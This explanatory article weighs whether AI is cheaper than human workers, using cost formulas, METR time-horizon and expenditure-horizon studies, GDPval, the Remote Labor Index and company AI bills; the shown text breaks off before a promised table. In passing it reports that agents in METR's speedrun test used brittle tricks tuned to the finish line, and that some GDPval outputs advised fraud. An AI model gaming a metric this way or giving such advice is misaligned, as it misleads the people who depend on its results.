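# Is AI cheaper than human workers? The costs of automating work and the case against rapid mass unemployment

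## What has to be compared when AI takes over a worker's task?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have extended it to tasks like drafting contracts, writing software and answering customers. AI agents can use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps by themselves. Some executives and economists expect these systems to replace a large share of office workers within a few years. Others expect the change to take decades, partly because an AI system that can do a task is not always cheaper than the person who does it now.

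An employer who hands a task to AI pays to run the system, and also pays for failed attempts, for someone to check and correct the results, and for fitting the system into the firm's data, software and procedures. The firm saves money only if these costs add up to less than the worker would have cost.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is one distinct piece of work, such as checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The US Department of Labor catalogues both in a database called O\*NET. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, or about 18.5 per occupation. AI can affect the tasks within a job differently. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, illustrates this with a nurse's job in its guide *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. In its example, AI cannot bathe a patient, but it helps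 the nurse draft discharge instructions and may take over ordering ward supplies entirely. It also creates new work, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

Most published figures on how much work AI "could do" measure exposure, which doesn't take prices into account. The most widely cited scores come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, *GPTs are GPTs*. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a task counts as exposed in that paper if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. By that test, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have half or more. The scores are also unreliable. Lund and colleagues cite a replication in which three newer AI models applied the same rubric, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. Averaging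 over a job's tasks is also a problem, because two occupations with the same average can fare quite differently if the exposed tasks in one of them form a chain or a bottleneck (*The Jagged Global Economy*, 2026).

Including costs lowers the figures considerably. For computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, Li and colleagues compared the estimated cost to a firm of reaching the accuracy each task requires with the pay the firm would save. When each firm built its own system, the tasks worth automating accounted for only about 11% of the pay going to vision-exposed tasks, though the share rose sharply when one system served the whole economy. The 11% covers only computer vision, so it is not an estimate for language models.

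Exposure also doesn't determine whether AI replaces the worker on a task or assists them. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for a single performance of a task, such as the review of one contract. Either the AI system does it outright, or a person does it faster with AI's help. Of the Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 that Anthropic classified, 52% involved AI assisting the person and 45% involved AI replacing them. The same task can be done either way, depending on the product. Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session doing so in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt.

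AI that only assists workers can still reduce employment, because a firm may need fewer people if each works twice as fast. Korinek and colleagues assume that cheaper work increases demand for it enough to absorb about half of the labour saved, leaving the other half available for other work.

### What the worker costs

The right benchmark for AI is the full labour cost, which is everything an employer pays for an hour of a worker's time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts this at $54.00 for full-time workers in US private industry in June 2026. Wages make up $36.97 of that, and the rest is benefits, including paid leave and legally required contributions.

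That figure leaves out office space, supplies and administration. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) recommends that analysts at the US health department who lack better data double the pre-tax wage, so that a lawyer paid $74.58 an hour costs $149.16. The same rule would raise the hourly cost of the average full-time worker from $54 to about $74. Using the bare wage therefore understates what AI could save, and using the doubled wage can overstate it, because rent does not fall when an invoice takes less time to check. Even the wage counts as a saving only if the firm pays for fewer hours or uses the freed hours for other useful work.

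### The comparison in symbols

Let *h* be the hours a person needs for the task and *w* the full labour cost of an hour. Let *c* be the computing cost of one result good enough to use, failed attempts included, and *r* the hours that people spend reviewing and correcting it. AI is cheaper on the task when

*c* + *w* × *r* < *w* × *h*

and the saving on each task is then *s* = *w* × (*h* − *r*) − *c*.

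There is also the integration cost, *F*, which the firm pays before it saves anything. If the firm does the task *n* times a year, the system lasts *T* years and *i* is the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future money, installation is worthwhile when

*F* < *ns*/(1 + *i*) + *ns*/(1 + *i*)² + … + *ns*/(1 + *i*)ᵀ

with any yearly upkeep subtracted from each year's savings. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build a model of the whole labour market on much the same rule.

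In an invented example, a task takes a person two hours at a full labour cost of $60 an hour, or $120 in total. An AI system does the task with $6 of computing, and a person then spends half an hour ($30) checking and fixing the result. The task now costs $36, which saves the firm $84. If installation costs $200,000, the system pays for itself after about 2,400 tasks, ignoring upkeep and discounting. The table varies one number at a time.

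| Change to the example | Cost per task with AI | Saving per task | Tasks needed to repay $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36 | $84 | about 2,400 |
| Computing is free | $30 | $90 | about 2,200 |
| Computing costs twice as much | $42 | $78 | about 2,600 |
| Review takes 15 minutes | $21 | $99 | about 2,000 |
| Review takes 1 hour | $66 | $54 | about 3,700 |
| Review takes 1 hour 30 minutes | $96 | $24 | about 8,300 |
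| Review takes 1 hour 54 minutes | $120 | $0 | never |

At these prices, a minute of review costs a dollar, so the entire computing bill equals the cost of six minutes of review. Making the computing free would raise the saving only from $84 to $90, but lengthening the review from half an hour to an hour and a half would cut it to $24. The reviewer may well be more senior than the person who used to do the task. At $120 an hour, the same half-hour of review would reduce the saving from $84 to $54.

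How quickly a firm recovers its $200,000 also depends on how many tasks it has. A firm with 10,000 such tasks a year needs just under three months, and one with 1,000 needs about two years and five months. A firm with 200 needs twelve years, by which time it will probably have replaced the software. Even if better AI eliminated the review and raised the saving to $114 a task, this last firm would still need about 1,750 tasks, or nearly nine years. Whether automation pays for itself therefore depends on volume for a small user (economists speak of a minimum viable scale) and almost entirely on review time for a large one.

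It is hard to establish how long review takes in practice, but Anthropic, which has good reason to keep it short, has reported on its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have instead built tools to monitor the agents. This lowers *r* but lets some errors through, and errors that reach customers add to the cost of using AI.

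### From a cheaper task to higher unemployment

If AI passes both tests on a task, firms still have to adopt it, and they are slow to do so even where the technology seems ready. In a March 2026 report, Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, estimated that a language model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but they saw substantial work use of Claude for only 33%. Authorising drug refills is also rated as fully exposed to language models, yet they had not observed Claude doing it. They suggest that legal limits, software requirements and the need for human verification may explain the gap. Because they counted only Claude, the true gap is probably somewhat narrower.

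Adoption then has to lead to lower staffing. A firm that saves $84 a task can cut staff, but it can also lower its prices and sell more, or give its people other work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Anthropic's customers are not a representative sample of firms, but the pattern is plausible because leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier than dismissing someone.

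Lower staffing raises unemployment only if the people affected look for other work and fail to find it. Vacancies may fall in one occupation while rising in a related one. A graduate whom no firm hires has clearly lost something, but if they go back to university, the unemployment rate does not change.

Korinek and colleagues put numbers on this chain. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI can affect 30% of the work people do in the economy, weighted by pay, and firms use it for 40% of that, or 12% of the total. AI replaces the worker in three quarters of those cases (9%), and new tasks offset a quarter of that loss, leaving a net displacement of just under 7%. In the mildest scenario, net displacement is 1%, and unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, net displacement is 27%, and nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs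 is unemployed.

Part of the difference lies in how easily people change occupation. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job move between those jobs and the rest of the economy. The two more severe scenarios assume that this becomes harder, since a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. The paper assigns no probabilities to the three scenarios. It also assumes the rate of adoption instead of deriving it from what AI costs a firm, so the model cannot by itself show whether the costs described above would hold adoption back.

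### The two forecasts

In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) sets out the case for rapid job loss as three premises: AI will be able to do most tasks in most white-collar professions within about a decade, employers will prefer it to people and lay off large numbers of workers, and too few new jobs will appear for the people laid off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

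The cost-based case against rapid mass unemployment is that even a capable AI system is often an expensive way to get an acceptable result. Failed attempts raise *c*, unreliable output raises *r* because somebody has to check even the good answers, and reorganising a firm around the system raises *F*. Employers therefore automate task by task, which gives the labour market time to adjust. The argument weakens if AI becomes reliable enough to need little checking, or if suppliers build a system once and spread its cost over thousands of firms.

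## How much does it cost to run an AI on a task, and why have some companies' AI bills exceeded salaries?

On programming tasks that current models do reliably, the computing often costs only a dollar or two. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software problems that the model always solved. At its highest effort setting, the average charge was $1.24. If the user waits for the result and their time is valued at the mean US wage of $33.54 an hour, about six minutes of waiting adds $3.38, bringing the total to $4.62.

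Longer tasks cost more, and the choice of model can affect the cost more than the task does. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran agents on long AI research and development tasks, such as writing code for graphics chips. The average cost per task ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest score, 0.790. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per task, so Claude Opus 4.7 cost more than five times as much for a score 0.018 higher.

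A firm that runs a small model on its own hardware may pay almost nothing per task. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent on a small local device used about a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour for each problem it solved, which costs well under a cent. The largest expense was labour, because somebody had to write and calibrate a checking script for each new type of task.

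The cost ratio is each of these prices divided by what a person would cost for the same task. Most of the evidence on how the ratio is changing comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do.

### Time horizons

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on more than a hundred tasks, and runs each AI agent six times on every task. Agents usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success at each task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that probability is 50%.

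A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success at its horizon is about 50% overall, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

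The horizon also shrinks quickly when the user needs more reliability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes both figures from METR's data file. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

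### Ord's case that the hourly cost is rising

Horizons have grown exponentially for seven years, and forecasters often extend the trend to predict when agents will manage tasks that take a person a week or a year. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the trend leaves out cost. METR's headline figures show the best an agent can do regardless of cost, and Ord compares this to Formula 1, where the cars show what is possible rather than what is practical. If agents can handle tasks three times as long each year but those tasks cost ten times as much, agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

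Ord therefore wanted to find an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the agent's horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it. He used a chart on which METR had plotted each agent's horizon against the amount it was allowed to spend per task. METR's total spending was unsuitable because METR keeps paying for computing until an agent has clearly stopped improving, and sometimes well beyond that point.

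For people, the line on this chart is nearly straight. An eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, at roughly $120 an hour. Agents' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, as extra spending buys less and less. Ord marked two points on each curve:

- The sweet spot is where the agent's hourly cost is lowest. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so each constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the sweet spot is where the cheapest such line just touches the curve.
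- The saturation point is where the slope has fallen to a tenth of that. From there on, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the agents cost between about 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Near the limit of their abilities they cost far more. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as the human engineer. On 90-minute tasks, the longest it could complete half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task that an engineer would do for $180.

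Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour at both points on the curve. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, agents will be too expensive to use when they first reach a given horizon, and practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the data. The chart covered only a few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend line. The prices for OpenAI's newer models were estimates based on o1, an older and particularly expensive model, so the true costs of o3 and GPT-5, which account for much of the apparent rise, could be several times lower.

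### The reply from METR's task data

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated each run's actual cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the model's price, rather than reading costs off a chart of budgets, and then divided the result by the human cost of the same task. For each model, it used tasks that the agent had completed and that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon. Recent frontier models completed these tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and this ratio did not trend upward across successive models.

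On this account, bills per task have risen because agents now take on bigger tasks, and a person also charges more for a day's work than for an hour's. The cost of AI relative to human labor would rise only if agents needed more computing for each hour of human work they replaced. Among completed tasks, this ratio was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

The reanalysis also estimated how fast horizons would have grown if users had refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. An agent then has to complete the task and also stay under the limit, so

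probability of an affordable success = probability of success × probability that a success is affordable

and the affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. With no limit on spending, horizons since 2024 have doubled about every three months. With a limit of 1/32 of the human cost, they have still doubled about every three months. For an engineer at $120 an hour, that limit is $3.75 for each hour of work replaced.

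The two analyses use much the same source, so the difference must come from the method. Ord's hourly cost at the saturation point is

budget allowed per task ÷ 50% horizon

and the two halves of this fraction describe different tasks. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at once, so an agent that starts to succeed on some eight-hour tasks pulls the whole curve to the right, and its 50% horizon might rise from an hour and a half to two hours. To get those successes, the budget has to be large enough to pay for an eight-hour task. Ord's method then divides this large budget by the two-hour horizon.

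Suppose an agent completes two-hour tasks for $2 each, or $1 an hour, and the occasional eight-hour task for $16, or $2 an hour. If counting the long successes requires a budget of $16 and the resulting horizon is two hours, the method divides $16 by two hours and gives a cost of $8 an hour, which is higher than the agent's hourly cost on any task.

The error can be large. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task before its overall horizon reached that range. Across the models in the reanalysis, the budget method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near the horizon. Because the error varies so much between models, it can also create a false trend.

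The reanalysis is more convincing about the trend, but its 3% figure is probably too low because it counts only successful attempts. At any given task length, an agent may succeed mainly on the tasks that are cheap for it. This is less of a problem at each model's 80% horizon, where most attempts succeed, and the ratios there were also well below 1 and did not rise. Including failed attempts raised the ratio for o1 and o3, which are expensive to run even when they fail, but changed it little for most other models.

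The human cost in the ratio is uncertain too. METR says that its timings probably overstate how long the work takes, because the people it hires don't know the project. If an employee who does know it needs a third of the time, a ratio of 3% becomes 9%. METR's tasks are also well specified, and a computer can grade them, so the ratio leaves out the cost of having a person check the result. The raw price comparison in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, leaves out that cost too.

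### The expenditure horizon

Both analyses concern tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Much skilled work has no set point at which it is finished, so the employer has to decide how much more to spend on improving the result. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for this kind of work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. An employer spending less than that gets more improvement from the agent, while one spending more gets more from the person.

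METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements had taken 142 hours and sped up training by 9.8% in total. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every contribution, then raised those estimates to match the interviews. Its final estimate was about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This leaves out much of the time contributors spent reading and thinking, so the true cost could be much higher.

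METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, over as long as five days, to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best results depend heavily on what the human work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
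| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of these gains, because some of the changes were brittle tricks tuned to the exact finish line. Experiments on graphics chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little.

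Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice doesn't give twice the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples, where the agent quickly picks the fruit it can reach and leaves none within reach for a second run. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. People are slower to start, but they can come up with new kinds of improvement, and their cost per 1% improvement has stayed roughly constant as the record has fallen. A sensible employer would use the agent first and pay people for the rest, though METR did not test people and agents working together.

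The Decoder noted that the test left out models released since, including Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect has run these on a related contest that concerns only the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the model. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between a starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, Opus 5 closed 54% and Fable 5 closed 82%.

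Fable 5 had closed only about 41% of the gap after 24 hours and reached its best result in a run of almost nine days, so it kept finding improvements for much longer than METR's agents did. Prime Intellect gives no dollar costs, so nobody can calculate an expenditure horizon from these runs, but the runs do suggest that METR's figures are already too low for the best models.

### Why some bills exceed payroll

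Some companies pay more for AI than for staff, which is puzzling if agents complete tasks for a few percent of the human cost. The best-known example is from the chipmaker Nvidia, where vice president Bryan Catanzaro told Axios in April 2026 that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees" (*AI can cost more than human workers now*). Catanzaro runs applied deep learning, which uses large amounts of computing to train and test models. He didn't separate that computing from the cost of AI assistants, so his remark is weak evidence of whether an agent is cheaper than an engineer.

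Uber is a more useful case because its bill came from staff using AI for ordinary programming. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had used up its AI budget for the year within a few months (Bratton, 2026, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). Uber had encouraged AI use with leaderboards that ranked employees by how much they used the tools. Willison (2026) points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could tell how popular coding agents would become. The overrun was therefore due as much to a poor forecast of use as to a high price.

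Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison calculates that using two tools up to the limit would cost $36,000 a year per engineer, or about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for Uber's US engineers. The tools would pay for themselves if they saved that engineer a little over four hours in a 40-hour week. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by August, Uber had four times as many employees using advanced AI tools and was paying less per token. Naga did not say whether the total bill had fallen.

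A company's AI bill is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens used per task and the number of tasks. The price has fallen steeply, but use has grown faster. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number consumed grew by 450%. At half the price, 5.5 times as many tokens cost 2.75 times as much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, reports a much larger increase at one company, where an executive privately estimated that spending on tokens had gone from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July. That autumn, *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026) described two warnings about rising costs from consulting firms.

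Part of this growth was waste. Some engineers competed to use the most tokens, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", and Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, mentions individual bills above $150,000 a month. These users are far from typical. The payments company Ramp tracks AI spending by its business customers, and Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives the figures for October:

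| Firms, by AI spending | Monthly AI spending per employee |
|---|---|
| Top 1% (median) | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $801 |
| Median firm | $16.32 |

An average full-time worker costs about $9,400 a month, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of $54 an hour. The top 1% of firms therefore spend more on AI per employee than an average worker costs, but less than the cost of a software engineer, which *'AI-pilled' firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI* puts at roughly $16,000 a month. The median firm spends the equivalent of 18 minutes of an average worker's time.

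Even the figure for the top 1% includes more than the cost of doing employees' work. Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 businesses and, according to TechInformed, include rented graphics chips and other infrastructure as well as subscriptions and tokens. Many of the heaviest spenders are technology companies backed by venture capital, and some presumably use this computing to run the products they sell.

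### What the bills imply for jobs

A firm's AI bill can exceed its payroll even when AI is cheap, if the firm uses a great deal of it. For example, a firm might spend $160,000 a month on ten engineers and $200,000 on AI. If AI costs 3% as much as an engineer for the same work, that $200,000 buys work that would have taken more than 400 engineers. The firm would never have hired that many, and much of the extra work may be worth very little. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said in a May interview that it was hard to connect the company's use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers (Fortune, 2026).

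Comparing AI bills with payroll is also misleading because payroll falls when AI replaces people. The chief executive of Swan AI, a start-up, boasted about the size of its Anthropic bill because the company aims to grow without hiring. A firm like that could spend more on AI than on staff and still have lower total costs than a competitor with a full workforce.

Most business use of AI still seems to depend on employees. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share of the tokens used by Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Agents that worked around the clock without supervision would use about as many tokens on Sundays as on other days. The evidence isn't conclusive, since even an unsupervised agent that processes invoices or answers customers would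 be busiest when other businesses are open.

High AI bills can lead a company to lay people off even if AI does none of their work. When Meta announced plans to lay off about 8,000 employees, it said in a memo that the cuts would help offset its other investments (Rogelberg, *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’*). To the extent that those investments are in AI, Meta is cutting staff to pay for computing, and the layoffs are not evidence that AI has replaced the workers.

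## What do mistakes and human checking add to the cost?

The computing an AI agent uses to complete a task may cost a few percent of what a person would, but the firm also pays for failed attempts and for the time someone spends identifying them.

### Try, check, redo

The simplest way to use an unreliable system is to let it try the task, check the result, and have a person redo the work if the result isn't good enough. Measure everything in dollars. Let *a* be the cost of one attempt by the AI, *r* the cost of reviewing it and *h* the cost of having a person do the task from scratch, and let *p* be the probability that the attempt is good enough to use. The firm always pays for the attempt and the review, but it pays for the person only when the attempt fails. The expected cost per accepted result is therefore

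*a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*

which is less than *h* only if

*p* > (*a* + *r*)/*h*

Suppose a task costs $400 when a person does it, an AI attempt costs $4 and a review costs $100. The AI saves money only if it succeeds more than 26% of the time. If it succeeds 15% of the time, the expected cost is $444, so the firm loses $44 a task even though each attempt costs a hundredth as much as the person's work. At 50%, the expected cost is $304. Free computing would lower the threshold only to 25%, while halving the cost of review would lower it to 13.5%.

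The firm can also pay for a second attempt before it turns to a person. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the costs are as follows.

| Chance of success | One attempt, then redo by hand | Up to two attempts, then redo by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $444 | $481 |
| 26% | $400 | $400 |
| 50% | $304 | $256 |
| 80% | $184 | $141 |
| 95% | $124 | $110 |

Retrying lowers the average cost if the AI's success rate is above the threshold, and raises it otherwise. With unlimited attempts, the average cost is (*a* + *r*)/*p*, where *a* is the cost of an attempt, *r* is the cost of a review, and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Because *p* can't exceed 1, the average can't fall below $104, the cost of one attempt and one review.

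### Errors that the reviewer misses

Reviewers also let some bad results through. If they miss a share *m* of them, and each missed error costs the firm *L*, the expected cost becomes

*a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *p*)*mL*

With a 50% success rate and a reviewer who misses one bad result in 20, this comes to $294 plus 2.5% of *L*. The AI is cheaper than the $400 person as long as a missed error costs less than $4,240. If a missed error costs $10,000, the AI's expected cost is $544. People make mistakes too. If 1% of the person's work, including work redone after a failed attempt, contained an equally costly error, the break-even cost of an error would rise to about $5,370.

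A firm can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop reviewing. Using an AI that is right 90% of the time without review costs $4 plus a tenth of *L*, and review is worth paying for only if an error costs more than about $1,450. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the threshold is about $10,900. Firms can therefore stop reviewing product descriptions much earlier than tax filings.

### GDPval

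In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) put measured costs into the same formula. Their test, built at OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Examples include preparing a medical equipment manufacturer's price quote and writing a report on an insurance claim. On 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's output with a professional's, without being told which was which. They rated the output of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of tasks.

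When OpenAI publicised the test, it claimed that AI models could do the tasks roughly 100 times more cheaply than experts. In the paper, the ratio for GPT-5 is 474, because the average task took $361 of a professional's time and about 76 cents of computing. These ratios leave out the cost of checking the output, redoing it when it falls short, and fitting the model into a firm's procedures.

Checking was expensive. An expert took 109 minutes on average to review an output, at a cost of $86. Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated how many times cheaper the work becomes once a firm pays for review and rework:

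| Model | Tasks on which it beat the professional | Computing only | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run, but it was the only one that cost more to use than having a professional do the work alone. GPT-5 saved about 15% with one attempt and 39% with repeated attempts. As long as a review costs $86, even a free model that never failed could make the work at most 4.2 times cheaper.

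Better models have moved some way towards that limit. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro was beating the professional on 60% of tasks and tying on another 14%. If the review cost stays the same and the small charge for computing is ignored, trying the model once and having a professional redo the tasks it fails would cut the cost by a factor of about 1.6, or 2 if ties count as successes.

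The paper's estimates of the savings are probably too low, because they assume that somebody has to redo every output that doesn't beat the professional's. When a second group of experts looked at GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often judged them usable but weaker, and rated only about 29% as bad or worse. If the firm redid only those, GPT-5's effective success rate would be at least 82%, and the average task would cost about $150 instead of $361. A supervisor would often review the professional's work too, so part of the $86 for review is not an extra cost of using AI.

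But the estimates leave out the cost of serious mistakes. The experts rated roughly 3% of the losing outputs as catastrophic, including wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. That is nearly 2% of all GPT-5's outputs. If nobody caught these mistakes and each cost $20,000, the expected loss per task would be about the same as the cost of the professional's time.

### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses longer projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in 23 fields of freelance work, worth more than $140,000 in total. They include animated advertisements, floor plans and 3D models of jewellery. The average project took 29 hours and cost the client about $600. Human evaluators compare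 the AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, as The Decoder reported. That score covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now puts Fable 5 at 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Each company has a newer model, so current agents can probably do better.

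At a 15.8% success rate, letting Fable 5 try a $600 project saves money on average only if the attempt and the review together cost less than $95. The evaluators allowed it up to $150 of computing per project, and an attempt that used it all would lose money on average even if the review were free. For Opus 4.8, the break-even cost is $50, equal to its computing budget. Most attempts presumably cost less than the maximum. A firm would also choose the projects on which an agent was most likely to succeed, and it could reuse parts of failed attempts, so AI may already pay for itself on some of this work.

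Both tests simplify the job in ways that favour the AI. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes as a single set of instructions with all the necessary information attached, while an employee usually has to find out what the client wants, track down the right files and keep the company's policies in mind. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with top marks on such tests would change professional jobs rather than take them over, with workers spending more of their time delegating and checking.

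Epoch AI has since tried a more realistic test on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, in which the AI has to gather the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The score measures how much of a marking scheme the models satisfied. It can't be read as a value of *p*, because somebody still has to find and supply what is missing from a report that meets two thirds of the requirements.

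### How the chance of success falls on longer tasks

The formula so far treats *p* as fixed, but on METR's software tasks it falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for this. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then decays exponentially, like a radioactive isotope, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. For a task of *t* hours and a 50% horizon of *T* hours,

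*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks completes a quarter of 16-hour ones. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Ord suggested that this happens because a long task is a chain of smaller ones that must all go right, and because agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

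Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to the same data:

*p* = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's rule. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that hasn't failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated that *k* is between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The estimate for every model was below 1, which persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

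The two curves imply quite different costs. The table is for an agent with an eight-hour horizon. It assumes that one attempt plus one review always costs 26% of what the person would, as in the $400 example, and that the firm keeps retrying until it gets a good result.

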